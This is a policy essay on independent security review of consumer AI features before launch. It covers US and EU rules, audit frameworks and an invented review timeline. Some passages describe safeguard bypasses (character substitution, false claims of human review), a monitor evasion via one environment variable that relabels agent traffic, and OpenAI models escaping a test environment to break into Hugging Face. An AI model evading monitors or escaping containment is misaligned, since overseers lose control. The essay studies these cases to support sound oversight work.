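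Finally, testers need notice of later changes. Claude in Chrome previously asked the user about each action, but it can now approve actions that a classifier judges safe. A test in which a person approved every action would not cover the new setting. Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 only 60 days after Opus 5. If testers keep some attacks and websites secret from the company, they can rerun them on each new version to see whether its resistance has improved in general or only against attacks the company already knew.

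## Does any government require outside review before launch?

Except in specialised fields such as medicine, neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law that makes companies submit new AI features to outside security testing before release. The US government tests some powerful models early, but only with the developers' agreement. From December 2027, EU law will require an outside body to assess certain kinds of software, but most manufacturers will still be able to assess their own.

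### Early access for the US government

On May 5, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased.

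Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what a model could do if somebody got past its protections. Few outside researchers get this kind of access. But evaluators learn little from such tests about how well the finished product protects its users.

The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. NIST describes the benefits as voluntary product improvements and a better understanding of AI within government, but does not promise public reports in its announcement. Still, SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that earlier work with Anthropic found ways around its safeguards, such as substituting characters or claiming that a human had already reviewed something. Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses.

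### The June order and the unpublished framework

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a separate voluntary process. It directs agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that include nondisclosure.

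The order counts the 30 days back from release to "other trusted partners", although press reports usually describe the period as 30 days before public release. If a company gives its partners a model several weeks before everyone else, the government could see it well over a month before the public does.

The White House finished its framework for testing AI models by the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

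Some of its contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It also limits which employees can use a model during the review and requires detailed logs of access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to the public version as possible, which should help reviewers test what the public will use.

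In September, six companies made a further set of promises to the White House, which included independent audits. The three arrangements differ in what they cover:

| | CAISI agreements | Framework under the June order | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | The developer agrees to give access | The developer takes part and the NSA director decides the model is covered | The company has signed |
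| Time for outside testing | NIST's announcement gives no fixed period | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No fixed period |
| Who sees the results | Government experts and the developer | The government, with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No published commitment to share audit results with the public |

Trump called the White House's safety accord with major AI developers "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Apple, which makes Private Cloud Compute, and Microsoft,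 which makes Recall, are not among the six companies.

### Why most consumer features fall outside

The June order mainly addresses what a model could do to other people's computers. R&D World (2026) describes the background to the order as Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that Mozilla used it to fix 271 in one version of Firefox. A consumer feature can expose its users without being able to find such flaws, as Recall's first version and Muse's share links did.

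Many features also use small models, which R&D World places below the order's threshold for now. A browser agent might run on a covered model, but testing whether that model can break into a power company does not show whether a hostile email can make the agent forward someone's messages. CAISI helped develop one of the sets of prompt injection attacks that Anthropic used to test Opus 5 for that danger, but the June order does not require such a test before release.

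### How voluntary is it?

The order rules out using the framework as a licence or permit, but the government has other powers. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, it used export controls in June to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, then worked with the company on their security before they returned. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request.

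In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who calls the framework a system of "soft compliance" because a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. That seems a fair description of the leading developers' position, but it hardly applies to the maker of a note-taking app, whom the government has no obvious reason to contact.

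### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is much closer to a security law for consumer features. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, including the manufacturer's remote servers if the product needs them for one of its functions. Manufacturers must assess the risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates. Who checks this depends on the type of product:

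| Product | Category in the Act | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Most software, apparently including ordinary messaging and note-taking apps | Default | The manufacturer |
| Operating systems, browsers, password managers, and general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes | Important, class I | The manufacturer, if it fully applies an approved standard or certification scheme; otherwise an outside body |
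| Hypervisors and firewalls | Important, class II | An outside body, or a recognised certification scheme |
| Smartcards and smart meter gateways | Critical | A certification scheme if the Commission makes one compulsory; otherwise the same as class II |

Windows and Chrome would therefore fall into class I, and Microsoft and Google could assess them without an outside body by following approved standards. If no suitable standard exists in time, they would need an outside body. The category for virtual assistants fits a voice assistant that controls lights and locks, but does not obviously fit a chatbot or an agent that answers email.

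A product's category depends on its core function, so including a component from a stricter category does not put the whole product in that category. Windows contains a hypervisor, for example, but is still an operating system under the Act.

Where the Act requires an outside body, the manufacturer chooses and pays it. In one procedure, the body examines the technical documentation and samples of the product's important parts. In another, it approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. The Act does not require the body to publish a full report. This process is closer to WhatsApp's audits than to an independent review, but customers may learn less from it, because Meta eventually released its auditors' findings.

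The Act entered into force in December 2024 and applies in stages. The rules on assessment bodies have applied since June 11, 2026. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, starting with a warning within 24 hours. The security requirements and the assessments apply from December 11, 2027. Products already on sale by then must meet those requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them, which could include adding a feature that changes the product's purpose or risks.

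An exemption for staged previews lets a company release unfinished software that does not yet comply, provided it labels the software clearly and offers it only for as long as testing requires. Volunteers could therefore use a feature before the assessment is complete. This would help outside researchers start early, but the exemption does not give them access to code or servers, or release them from a confidentiality agreement.

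### AI laws in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act requires little outside security testing for ordinary features. Its cybersecurity requirements for finished systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. A tool that summarises messages or searches a user's screen history would not normally be high-risk. Most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance, with the main exception being biometric systems.

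The Act also regulates the models behind such tools. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits developers of the most powerful models to having qualified outsiders evaluate those models. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. Developers that sign can skip the outside evaluations if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find no suitable evaluator. The evaluations cover large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control. The code's security measures are mostly meant to prevent theft of the model.

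Under rules from 2023, China requires companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. These checks deal largely with a model's output, including politically forbidden content, so they do not replace security tests that attack the storage and permissions around it.

### Consumer protection law

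A company that doesn't have to test a feature may still break the law by making an unsupported claim about it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Its 1984 policy on advertising requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes it. If the company had no such basis, finding supporting evidence later does not undo the violation.

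How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would expect. A company that claims to have a particular kind of evidence must have it, so Microsoft could not lawfully advertise an independent penetration test of Recall that never took place. But companies do not have to publish their evidence under this rule, so customers cannot demand to see the unnamed vendor's report, although the FTC can.

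The rule is easier to apply to precise claims than to vague ones. If a company promises never to send recordings off a phone, evidence could show that the promise is false. A company could defend a word like "private" as general praise, though context can give even a vague word a specific meaning.

The FTC imposed outside security review on Zoom, but only about four years after the company began advertising end-to-end encryption. In November 2020 the agency alleged that Zoom had made this claim since at least 2016 while keeping keys that could have let it read customers' meetings. Under the settlement, Zoom had to check software updates for security flaws and have an outside assessor examine its security programme every two years.

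Duball notes that in September 2026 Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the FTC. The remark did not change the FTC's legal powers, but it may be a sign that the White House expects the agency to play only a small part.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar rule. Courts and authorities can require a trader to provide evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak.

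### What medical device reviewers receive

Since 2023, US law has required makers of many connected medical devices to include cybersecurity information in the applications they submit to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the devices. This information includes a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components.

In its guidance, the FDA also asks for diagrams of the system, an analysis of likely attacks, and test results. A penetration test report should describe the testers' independence and expertise, the scope and length of the test, the methods, and the findings. If an outside firm did the work, the FDA asks for the firm's original report.

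The FDA aims to decide within 90 days on the most common type of application, which compares a new device with one already on the market. The 90 days exclude time the company spends answering questions, so the whole process often takes longer. FDA staff mostly examine evidence and do not attack the device themselves. The public does not normally get the security test reports.

Payment terminals get more direct testing. Manufacturers send them, with source code and design documents, to laboratories approved by an industry council, and the laboratories try to extract PINs and cryptographic keys. The council publishes the hardware and firmware versions of approved terminals, so a shop can check that it is buying a version that passed.

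Neither system would fit AI features without changes. A terminal does one narrow job and may stay on sale for years, whereas Anthropic replaced the model behind its browser agent after 60 days. At that pace, reviewers who spent 90 days on every new model would never catch up. The FDA avoids part of this problem by letting companies install routine security patches without a new application. A similar rule for AI features could require a full review only for changes that affect a security claim.

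### Objections to outside review

Concern about delay has already shaped American policy. A May draft of the June order allowed up to 90 days for government access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's major releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At the 2026 pace, a 90-day review would have lasted nearly two release cycles, while 30 days is about three-fifths of one.

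Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. He told R&D World that the pace is why the industry needs agreements that at least let somebody measure the risks. Review can also overlap with development, so it doesn't have to delay a launch by its full length. Trail of Bits did its main work on WhatsApp in four weeks, while Meta was still developing the system. Skipping a review can cause delays too, as with Recall, which reached general release ten months after its original date.

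Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. The two WhatsApp audits took about 175 person-days. At an assumed $2,500 a day, that is roughly $440,000, which is a trivial expense for Meta but could exceed a small app's yearly revenue. The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses this by letting most manufacturers assess themselves and requiring lower assessment fees for small firms, although a small company's app can hold messages as private as WhatsApp's.

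Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, warned in SecureWorld that government review must not become a bottleneck or "a checkbox exercise". CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations doesn't show whether the reviews changed anything. The safeguard bypasses that Anthropic fixed are better evidence that testing can lead to improvements. SecureWorld also questions the stability of CAISI, which has no permanent legal basis and lost one director after four days. A company that dislikes CAISI's findings may be able to wait for the center to change.

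Secrecy has drawn the broadest opposition. According to Forlini, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that the public cannot judge the tests because both the framework and the government's evaluations are secret. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) also raises a concern about competition, because the White House showed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

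A White House official replied that the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The argument for keeping the tests themselves secret is better, because developers could train a model to do well on published questions, and attackers could learn from them which abilities the government worries about most.

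That argument does not cover the rest of the framework. In a letter of September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than two dozen other groups accepted that the government may need to withhold some parts, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The payment industry already publishes its security requirements for terminals while keeping the laboratories' detailed reports private.

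## What would a workable standard for pre-launch review contain?

No general law requires outside review of consumer AI features before launch, so a standard would have to draw on existing practice and proposals. The most detailed proposals concern AI models. Three papers from 2026 cover the access testers need, how much confidence an audit can justify, and the terms on which outsiders can work inside a company.

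### Access levels for testing models

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, published in January 2026, separates three things a company can give testers: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines them into three access levels (AL), each including everything in the previous level.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
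|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training and with filters switched off | Standing instructions, available tools, and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box, adding word probabilities, the filters' responses and some further training | Detailed settings and the company's own test methods | At least 20 business days | A large jump in ability |
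| AL3 | White-box, adding the internals of the model and its filters | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the results |

The 20-day figure comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats it as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers mostly run existing tools and catch obvious problems. They rarely have time to design a new test or repeat one that failed for technical reasons. Extra documents don't make up for a short schedule, because testers have no time to use them.

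### Assurance levels for audits

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into levels by how much confidence they justify. An audit at the first level takes from a few weeks to a few months, covers one system, and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. At the second level, auditors spend months repeating some of the company's own tests, interviewing staff in several departments, and checking that the model they tested is the one in use. At the third level, auditors work for several years and can examine any part of the company. An audit at the fourth level should detect even deliberate deception, partly by inspecting the hardware.

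Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a first-level audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered the first level achievable, expected the second to be achievable by mid-year, and described the fourth as infeasible.

These grades are useful for consumer features because readers can learn from them what an audit cannot rule out. For instance, a three-week review that finds no problems cannot rule out deliberate concealment.

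### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. They want the two sides to agree on four areas before work begins:

- Access rights cover what evaluators may examine and how they can ask for more when they find something unexpected.
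- Security and information handling covers the devices evaluators use, the records of their activity, and the notes they may keep.
- Independence covers conflicts of interest, rotation of evaluators, and waiting periods before they take a job with the company or a competitor.
- Legal protection includes a safe harbor for agreed work, a procedure for court demands, and the right to blow the whistle.

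Companies have tried this at least twice. In March 2026, one person from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR found that changing one environment variable, a setting a program reads from its surroundings, could relabel an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitor.

In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting outside evaluators with this kind of access.

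Most outside testers get less time. Those who examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week before release. They would have had roughly four times as long even under AL1. As of January 2026, no leading developer appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days.

### What carries over to consumer features

The access levels measure how deeply a tester can look into a model, but the problem is often outside the model, as it was with Meta's share links. The levels fit better where a claim depends on a model's behaviour, as with prompt injection. For such claims, AL1 is close to what testers need because it lets them switch filters on and off.

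Brundage and colleagues' warnings about partial audits are easier to apply to consumer features. One is that auditors may examine a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one, which could happen if reviewers tested a phone app but not the browser extension that uses the same account. Another is that safe components can form an unsafe whole, as Recall's strong enclave and poorly protected timeline program did.

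The terms for embedded evaluators suit features that depend on a company's servers. METR found a flaw at Anthropic similar to the one Trail of Bits found at WhatsApp. In both cases, an ordinary setting could defeat a safeguard. METR described the flaw it found as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know the infrastructure. But Charnock and colleagues also recommend a continuous presence with public reports at least every quarter. That may be reasonable for a company whose servers process private messages from hundreds of millions of people, but would be excessive for a note-taking app.

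### Claims, access and the version under test

A standard for consumer features could have eight elements. The first would be a list of testable claims, which the company would publish before the review. The list would state what the feature protects, from which attackers and under what conditions, with numbers for anything that is a matter of degree. Microsoft and Hagenah could disagree about whether Recall "restricts" malware partly because Microsoft had never given a number.

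Vague wording is common in AI companies' safety policies too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these policies against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the weakness seems avoidable.

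A list of claims also creates a bad incentive, because a company can avoid testing by making no claims. The standard would therefore need to require every company to say what a feature that handles private content collects, where the data goes, who can read it, and when the company deletes it. Reviewers should also reserve perhaps a fifth of their time for parts of the feature that no claim mentions, because otherwise they would probably miss flaws like the Muse links.

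The access reviewers need then depends on the claims they are testing. They need debugging tools and design documents to test a claim about encrypted storage, and server code, backup settings and logs to test one about deletion. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. For consumer features, it is probably enough to list the claim publicly as untested, because customers can understand that and the company can hardly dispute it.

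Reviewers can examine the most sensitive material in a secure evaluation facility, usually a room at the company with computers that record their activity and prevent them from taking copies away. Lawyers in American patent cases already inspect the other side's source code under similar rules. The facility should also protect the reviewers, so Brundage and colleagues want it to keep the company from watching or influencing the tests. A company that knew which attacks the reviewers had tried could block only those attacks without fixing the underlying flaw.

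Ensuring that the reviewed version matches the released one is difficult because, as *Expanding External Access* warns, a model may change significantly during a 20-day review. Reviewers can deal with this by spending most of their time on a nearly finished version, then running a shorter test on the release candidate, the build the company intends to ship. They would publish the hashes and server settings for that build.

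### Time, reviewers and publication

The minimum period could be 20 business days for the main test, with separate time for fixing flaws and retesting. That number comes from rules for AI models, and nobody seems to have studied whether it suits features. It matches the four weeks of Trail of Bits' main WhatsApp review, but that audit took about 60 person-days, and one reviewer would provide only 20 in the same time. A standard should therefore set a minimum amount of work as well as a minimum period.

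The company should not choose the reviewers alone, because reviewers who hope for another contract have a reason to be lenient. It could pick one team and let an outside body, such as a consumer organisation or a group of universities, choose a second from open applications. The two WhatsApp audits suggest that a second team would also find flaws the first one missed. Charnock and colleagues would require evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid payments that depend on the result. They advise against excluding everyone with past ties to the industry, since few people have the necessary skills.

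Reviewers also need the right to publish on a fixed date, normally launch day. Recent agreements have given them less. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR and Redwood's report, apart from an agreed description of the work and its terms. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a company block the findings and disclose only the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but customers would know about as little as they did about the unnamed vendor's review of Recall.

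A narrower right to request deletions is easier to defend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting companies remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" would need a tight definition, since news of any serious flaw might reduce sales. Reviewers should also be able to say whether the deletions affect their conclusions.

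Reviewers can prove they knew about a flaw by a certain date without revealing it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes a public ledger in which the company records a hash of each security finding. Once the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the finding, and anyone can check that it produces the same hash. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash and date remain. With a ledger like this, customers could later confirm that reviewers had written up a flaw before launch.

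### Reports and later changes

Volunteers and outside researchers will find flaws too, so the standard needs a clear route for reporting them. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems for AI flaws. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and nine allowed public disclosure. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many of the AI researchers they consulted did not know which reporting routes existed.

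The FLARE-AI reporting form has six required fields. It can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases, which would help with a system like WhatsApp's, where a flaw might involve Meta, AMD, NVIDIA or Fastly. Reporters can also download the finished report and send it themselves.

A report about a serious flaw must reach someone who can postpone the launch. METR's public account of its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for cases where the company declined to fix something. Charnock and colleagues recommend making a senior employee responsible for the response, with escalation to the board.

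The last element is a new review after a serious incident or a major change, such as a new kind of data, a new place to store it, wider permissions, or a new model. Reviewers would repeat only the tests that the change or incident affects. If a browser agent got a new model, for instance, they would redo the prompt injection tests but not re-examine how the app encrypts its files. Routine security patches would need no review unless they altered a component that enforces a claim.

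### An invented schedule: the screen-reading assistant

Suppose a laptop maker plans to launch an assistant on Thursday, October 28, 2027. When the user holds down a key, the assistant reads the screen. It can then answer questions or fill in a form, and it keeps a history so that the user can ask about earlier screens. The company publishes four claims:

- The assistant reads the screen only while the user holds down the key.
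- Screen images, and text taken from them, never leave the laptop.
- Programs that the user has not approved cannot read the history.
- In a defined set of attacks, fewer than one in 1,000 hidden instructions makes the assistant act against the user's wishes.

Of the five reviewers, the company chooses a team of three, two for the laptop software and one for the servers. An outside body chooses the other two. One of these two tests hidden instructions and needs about 3,000 varied attempts without a success to support the claim. The other examines whatever the claims leave out.

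| Dates in 2027 | Work | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| July 12–30 | The company publishes its claims, signs the agreements, and hands over documents, laptops and test accounts | 10 person-days |
| August 2–27 | The reviewers carry out the main test over 20 business days | 100 person-days |
| August 30–October 8 | The company fixes flaws and runs a public preview, while reviewers check the fixes and draft their report | 20 person-days |
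| October 11–22 | Some of the reviewers test the release candidate for 10 business days | 30 person-days |
| October 28 | The company launches the assistant, and the reviewers publish their report | None |

The total is 160 person-days, slightly less than the two WhatsApp audits combined. At an assumed $2,500 a day, the work would cost $400,000, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a first-level audit. The company would also have to pay for a liaison and some of its engineers' time.

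On Monday, October 18, ten days before the launch, a reviewer finds that the release candidate keeps its list of approved programs in a file that any program can edit. Malware could add itself to the list and read the user's whole history. The company introduced this flaw in September while fixing another, so the main test could not have found it.

A reviewer who finds a flaw reports it that day to the executive who can postpone the launch, and records a hash of the report in a public ledger. Under the agreement, the company has two business days to reproduce the flaw and decide how to respond.

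The company could fix the flaw and delay the launch. If it delivers a corrected build on Friday, October 22, the reviewers get five business days to test it, because the fix changes a component that enforces a claim. They finish on October 29, and the company can launch on Monday, November 1, four days late. Three reviewers working those five days would add $37,500 to the cost.

The company could also remove the history and launch on time. The reviewers would need a day or two to confirm that the new build stores nothing. Hiding the history with a server setting would not be enough, because the company could switch it back on. Restoring the history later would count as a major change.

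If the company launches with the flaw anyway, the reviewers publish on October 28 as planned. They state that the claim about unapproved programs is false and that the flaw has not been fixed. They withhold the technical details until the company releases a fix or until January 16, 2028, 90 days after they reported the flaw, whichever comes first. Customers would still be at risk, but they would know to leave the history off.

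The agreement also needs a final publication date in case the company keeps postponing the launch. January 31, 2028 would give the company three extra months. After that, people using the public preview could read the findings even if the finished product never launched.

### Leaks and legal exposure

Deep access exposes unreleased plans, source code and descriptions of unfixed flaws. A company can reduce this risk with accounts that expire, permission to see only what a test requires, and records of every file opened. These controls take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could become less independent if a company controls their notes too tightly.

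Rivals might also learn something from reviewers who work for several companies. Requiring reviewers to wait before working for a competitor reduces this risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that a reviewer bound by a waiting period could be less of a risk than an employee who is free to join a competitor immediately.

Written findings may end up in court. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach of its systems. A company might therefore prefer not to commission a report that lists its mistakes. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary assessments could create legal risks for well-intentioned companies and spare those that refuse. An agreement can require reviewers to warn the company about a court demand and to seek confidential treatment, but some legal risk remains. A legal requirement that covered every competitor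 would address the problem better than such an agreement.

### Delay, small firms and dependence on invitations

The invented review lasts more than 15 weeks, but most of it overlaps with the company's normal development. The most likely cause of delay is the test of the release candidate, which begins 17 days before launch. A company that replaces its model every two months could not repeat the whole schedule each time, but it could repeat the prompt injection tests. With enough accounts, these take only hours to run, though people would need longer to prepare new attacks and examine the results.

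Small firms have a stronger objection. Even a reduced review, by two people over 20 business days, would cost $100,000 at the same daily rate. A small developer could lower the cost by making fewer claims and using storage that the operating system's maker has already had reviewed. Several developers could also share a fund and a secure facility. Those that still could not afford a review might be allowed to launch with a plain notice that the feature had not been independently tested. This would be fairer than keeping them off the market, but it would leave their users with less protection.

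Anthropic (2026) offers free security scans to open-source projects, which may help small teams that publish their code. A scan can't replace a review, since it might not detect that a correctly written feature sends data to the wrong place.

A fixed right to publish does not make reviewers independent if they rely on invitations, because a company may not rehire someone who publishes harsh criticism. Rotating reviewers weakens this pressure, but each new team has to learn the system from scratch. Letting an outside body choose some of the reviewers seems more promising, provided it does not depend on the same few companies for funding.

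### Has AI made review cheaper?

AI models now find software flaws in large numbers. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos models. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that these organisations found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Across both groups, more than 33,000 flaws are rated critical or high severity.

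These figures show that searching for flaws has become much faster, but a complete review may not be cheaper, because people still have to decide which findings matter and fix them. Anthropic acknowledged in October that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough, despite the partners' discoveries. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts now see repairs as the bottleneck. AI-written patches can also introduce new flaws (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026), so the test of the release candidate is more important.

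Suppose AI tools halve the 100 person-days of the invented assistant's main test but also produce 80 possible flaws, each of which takes a person half a day to confirm or dismiss. The reviewers would save 50 person-days but spend 40 of them checking the possible flaws. They would finish only slightly sooner, but they would have searched far more of the code.

AI also does little to replace access. A model given the source code of Private Cloud Compute might well have found the empty validation function that Selmanaj used, but no model could have detected from the published code that Apple's live servers were skipping a signature check.

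### Do attackers gain as much?

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the same abilities help attackers. The company's generally available models therefore block most cyber work, and it relaxes the restrictions for people it has vetted. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* conceded that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of its most capable cyber model. Attackers can also use open-weight models, which are some months behind the best closed models and which no company can monitor once they are on someone else's computer.

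Attackers seem to have exploited few of the flaws that AI has found for defenders. The Hacker News reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Project Glasswing and found that attackers had exploited only two. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample leaves out any flaws that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves.

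Defenders have their clearest advantage before launch. Reviewers can give an AI model the source code and design documents before most attackers have the product. After launch, attackers can run similar tools on the released app, and a flaw that once might have gone unnoticed for a year could be found much sooner. AI may therefore increase the value of a pre-launch review more than it reduces the price.

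However, independent researchers may not get the best tools. Anthropic's programme has three tiers. Individuals with a record of reporting vulnerabilities can apply for the most restricted tier, but only organisations can apply for the one that permits penetration testing, according to Claims Journal. In one evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, safeguards blocked 46 of 50 cyber tasks in the most restricted tier and none in the penetration testing tier, where the model completed 34.

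A researcher working alone could therefore have weaker tools than a security firm, and perhaps than a criminal using an unrestricted model. Anthropic also decides who gets access, and it sells a browser agent that those researchers might want to attack. If Anthropic's terms allowed it, the outside body that selects reviewers could apply for the tools as an organisation and provide them to those reviewers.
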